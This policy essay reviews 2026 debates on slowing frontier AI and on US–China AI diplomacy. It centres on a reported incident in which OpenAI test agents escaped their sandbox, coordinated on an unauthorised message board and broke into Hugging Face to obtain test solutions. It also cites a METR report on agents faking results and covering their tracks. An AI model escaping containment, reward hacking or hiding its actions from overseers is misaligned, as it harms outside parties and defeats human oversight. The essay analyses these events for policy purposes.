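Some of the alarm concerned models that few people could use, such as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic released only to a limited group. The White House's temporary ban in June on Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5, applied only outside the United States, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAIやAnthropicトップが異例の「AI減速」支持 トランプ氏は拒否、中国との競争を優先* (2026). The ban therefore did not stop criminals in the United States from misusing the models.

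The attack on Hugging Face, a company where developers store and share AI models, was more frightening because no criminal was involved. In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their safeguards weakened. The models escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face without human instruction. They were looking for the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) dates the break-in to 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed it on 19 July and told the public two days later.

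METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, discusses several causes. One is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Another is that the agents had very hard tasks and no safe way to give up.

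OpenAI lost control of these agents by Uuk and colleagues' definition, but probably not by the stricter one in the Singapore Consensus, since OpenAI still seems to have had a way to regain control. The agents were also pursuing a test score rather than power, and they did little economic damage. But they attacked a real company, while most of the earlier evidence came from simulated systems.

In May, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, such as by escaping from test environments, faking results or covering their tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their best internal models. All four companies are American, so the report does not show what happens in Chinese laboratories.

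METR's 91-page report gave outsiders only a limited view of the July attack. The agents had been hacking through various systems for two months, but OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. It also let the researchers into its offices for only a few days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR used AI to help read the agents' records, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found that this AI accepted the agents' own reasoning too readily.

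Both problems would be worse under an international agreement. A friendly American non-profit could examine only one week out of two months, and inspectors working for China could expect even less access. Some researchers also hope to use AI systems to help inspect data centres, which is risky if those systems treat the suspect's claims as true.

Many companies reacted to the attack by defending models that anyone can download. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that dozens of them, led by Nvidia, formed an alliance to build open tools for cyberdefence. Days earlier, many of the same companies had urged the US government not to ban downloadable models. Defenders do need good tools, but users can sometimes remove the safeguards on downloadable models. People generally thought these models were only three to six months behind the ones that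 had attacked Hugging Face. On that estimate, anyone would have access to similar abilities by early 2027.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Pressure to slow down had been building for months. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) mentions calls from Anthropic in early June and from Sam Altman of OpenAI in late July. More than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI development. In early September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

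On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published a plan in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if it had been more capable and no better behaved. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

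The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Evaluators inside the companies.** Each leading company gives outside experts permanent access much like that of employees. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Some banks already have government supervisors working inside them.
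2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because competition law may forbid some of this.
3. **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** The United States and its allies seek an agreement with countries such as China, as far as they can verify compliance.

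Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei did not want anyone to stop training models. When an open letter called for a pause in 2023, he saw little use for the extra time because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. He argues that today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

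The essay asks democracies to limit themselves before China has agreed to anything, even though Amodei supports an American lead. In January, according to Semafor, he still wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies. He reconciles the two positions by trying to slow China as well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still wants export controls on chips and better protection against theft and distillation.

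A rough calculation shows how much the plan depends on these measures. Suppose American companies are one year away from a dangerous level of AI at their normal speed, and they slow down to reach it later. The table shows how fast China could advance, as a share of normal American speed, without reaching that level first.

| American lead at the start | Slowdown of 6 months | Slowdown of 1 year | Slowdown of 2 years |
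|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 83% | 63% | 42% |
| 6 months | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 12 months | 133% | 100% | 67% |

With a six-month lead, the United States could slow down by a year and still arrive first only if China advanced at less than three-quarters of normal American speed. To arrive six months before China, it would have to hold China to 60% of that speed. Without the export controls or an agreement with China, the slowdown could give China the lead that Amodei wants to keep, so the controls do not contradict the second step.

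But they do make the third step harder, because a government trying to hold its rival to 60% of its own speed will find it hard to persuade that rival to slow down voluntarily as well.

Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposes American laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The laws would also govern the general pace of development and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

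These speed limits would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Many on both sides of the debate believe that full self-improvement can turn a small lead into a decisive one. If they are right, a Chinese company that allowed it could overtake American companies that did not. Amodei's plan therefore most needs China's agreement on the kind of research he most wants to restrain, and that agreement would be among the hardest to verify.

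### Who agreed and who refused

Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit independent evaluators to OpenAI too, according to posts quoted in several accounts. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", which did not commit him to any policy. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported a slower pace, and Nadella warned against letting a handful of companies control the technology. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

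OpenAI had already slowed down a little because of the incidents. It had interrupted the training of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September while the company put new safeguards in place. OpenAI was reacting to its own agents' behaviour and did not need an agreement with anyone to do so.

Other companies might not follow such an example. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* guesses that AI would slow by less than 10% if any one company dropped out. That company's staff and investors might move to a competitor, which would then have more talent and computing power. The newsletter suggests instead that companies say publicly that they will slow down if their competitors do, lobby governments for a coordinated slowdown and work out how to verify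 it. A pause by one superpower alone would matter much more than a pause by one company, but the other superpower could also hire the idle staff and buy the idle chips.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, also questioned Amodei's motives. Anyone who is ahead gains something if everybody slows down equally, which is a good reason to let someone else set the rules, but Amodei could still be right about the danger.

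Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to make their AI safe. Meta had delayed its own Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that competitors do the same, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. Such incentives work when a company sees the danger in time, but OpenAI presumably had them too and still took six days to notice the Hugging Face break-in. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thought Amodei's plan far too weak and called for an immediate, indefinite international moratorium.

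Trump rejected the idea within two days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that he repeated his slogan about winning while speaking to journalists at his golf resort in Ireland. He blamed "negative" forces for raising things about AI that he said would not happen, and he has called the fear that AI might take over the world a "hoax". He agreed with the case for racing that AI is worth winning, but denied that it is dangerous.

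Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the Chinese side also dismissed the proposal, calling it a "Cold War playbook". The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold China back "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The complaint about barriers is fair, since Amodei openly asks for them, but the one about monopolies leaves out that American companies would have to slow down too. Chinese leaders had much the same reason for suspicion as Karpf, since the proposal to slow the race came from its leader, which wanted to keep its lead.

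Trump's government then adopted the part of Amodei's plan that least affects the race. On 29 September Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of it.

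Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". The outside auditor resembles Amodei's first step. But none of the four layers limits how fast anyone may advance, and at the signing Trump said the contest with China would have a winner, a loser and "probably" no second place.

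### Beijing and Washington: what the two governments wrote down

Trump and Xi held the first of their three meetings in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. They agreed to open official talks on AI, but it was a minor part of the visit. Xinhua's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. summit and common understandings* lists eight fields in which the two countries would have more exchanges, including tourism and agriculture but not AI. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* also leaves AI out of its summary of American results, which includes new boards for trade and investment and an order for 200 Boeing aircraft.

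Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Amodei had published his essay. This time both governments included AI in their written accounts of the summit. The American account is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose contents appear in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh.

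| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| The name "super intelligence" | The two leaders agreed to use it | Not mentioned |
| Military crises | Not mentioned | The armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" |
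| Nuclear arms control | Trump argued for talks that include Russia | Not mentioned |

The two texts match closely on the dialogue and the channel, which is good evidence that officials negotiated the wording. However, they use different names for the technology. This may be harmless, but Liu Chong of CICIR had wanted the two countries to start with a shared vocabulary. Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or limits the development of AI.

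Wang claimed more when he briefed reporters afterwards. According to Global Times' *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-US relationship*, he said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, and had pointed out that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". Pandey (2026), in *Xi-Trump Talks*, attributes the latter remark to Xi alone. That seems more likely, because Trump would have been criticising his own export controls if he had agreed with it.

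Even the words both governments used may mean different things to them. Both texts describe a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Wang said that fairness included "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", but such an advantage is hard to distinguish from the technological dominance that Trump demanded in 2025.

### What an incident channel could do

The channel for incidents is the most useful result of the year, and the attack on Hugging Face shows both why it is needed and how it might fail. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua had warned that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, and the company's engineers had traced the attack to OpenAI within a day or two, Chinese officials could have used the channel to ask Washington for an explanation. But Washington might have had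 none to give, because OpenAI itself did not know what had happened until 19 July.

Washington might not have known even then, because American companies can keep such incidents to themselves. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman who wants to make reporting compulsory, told *The Indian Express* that this was why he couldn't be sure the July attack was unprecedented. Even with a direct line to Beijing, American officials would depend on what companies chose to disclose.

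Even if the official knew that an AI had acted without orders and said so, Chinese officials would want evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack would offer the same excuse. That evidence could include records of what the agents did and a report by investigators China had reason to trust. METR's inquiry is a start, but OpenAI set its terms. Each country could, without the other's permission, require its companies to report incidents and let independent experts investigate them. The channel would work much better if both countries did this first.

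### Shenzhen: what the leaders only said

In November Trump and Xi met for the third time that year, in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" on AI were needed, but gave no details. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to a December column by Thorbecke. Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, under which humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

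That promise would go much further than the Lima statement of 2024, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It could apply to a drone choosing a target or a computer responding to a cyberattack, where speed is an advantage and keeping a person involved would slow the response. Military commanders on both sides would therefore want to know exactly what "involved" meant, and whether merely approving a machine's choices would count.

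Without a written text, neither side can show that the other has broken its word. If an American system fires without a human decision, Washington can say that Bessent was describing a general principle. China can say that it never agreed to his wording. A spoken understanding may still help, because officials can refer to it when they negotiate a written one. The Lima statement began as a single sentence that the White House published, but Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 without producing a comparable sentence on military AI.

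The three meetings dealt with AI accidents, misuse and military decisions, which two states can discuss without slowing their AI development. None of the commitments in the September texts would have prevented either country from training a more powerful model.

### Other governments and the US Congress

An AI catastrophe would also harm countries that aren't leading the race, though they would have had little say in how it came about. On 9 November six such countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

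Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He can bring governments together but cannot make the United States and China, the two that matter most, accept limits.

The US Congress could do more, since it can bind the companies that are furthest ahead. Subramanyam co-sponsored a bill called the FRONTIER Act and asked to co-sponsor the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Both bills are domestic, but they would also help diplomacy. If American law required companies to report incidents, American officials would have information to share with Beijing. If it required a working way to shut a model down, the United States could offer to use it in return for similar restraint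 by China.

### Cooperation without a slowdown

The incidents were at most part of the reason for the US–China talks. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold official talks, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so that attack cannot have prompted the agreement. Earlier warnings about Mythos may have contributed, and so may the progress of Chinese companies, as Xiaomeng Lu suggests.

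The incident channel is better evidence that alarm can lead rivals to cooperate. The two governments agreed to it about nine weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and it addresses the problem the attack exposed. Although the attack hurt nobody, they acted faster than the United States and the Soviet Union did in agreeing to a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis.

But a shared channel requires each side to give up almost nothing, whereas a slowdown means giving up something each side wants. The company heads who asked for a slowdown know the technology far better than Trump or Xi, and some of them had changed their minds after years of saying that the United States must stay ahead. They did not persuade Trump, who still expected a winner and a loser. In remarks at the White House reported by Financial Express' *US-China talks*, Xi described healthy competition as a race in which each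 side tries to catch up with the other, rather than one with winners and losers.

Those remarks resemble the case in RAND's model where only one government sees a large shared danger and both race anyway. The resemblance may be misleading, because a country that is behind has an obvious reason to say that winning doesn't matter, and Xi did not propose a slowdown either. Neither president has publicly said he would slow down if the other did, although protesters have been demanding the same promise from the heads of AI companies.

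The events of 2026 are only weak evidence of what the two governments would do in a worse emergency. Sceptics could dismiss the Hugging Face attack because it did little damage. A more destructive attack might persuade both leaders that their own AI threatens them, as Amodei hopes his warnings will. It might equally persuade one of them that the other had attacked, particularly if the channel was still untested. The December G20 summit in the United States is a more immediate test. Xi said in September that he intended to come, and he and Trump could use the meeting to put in writing what they only talked about in Shenzhen.
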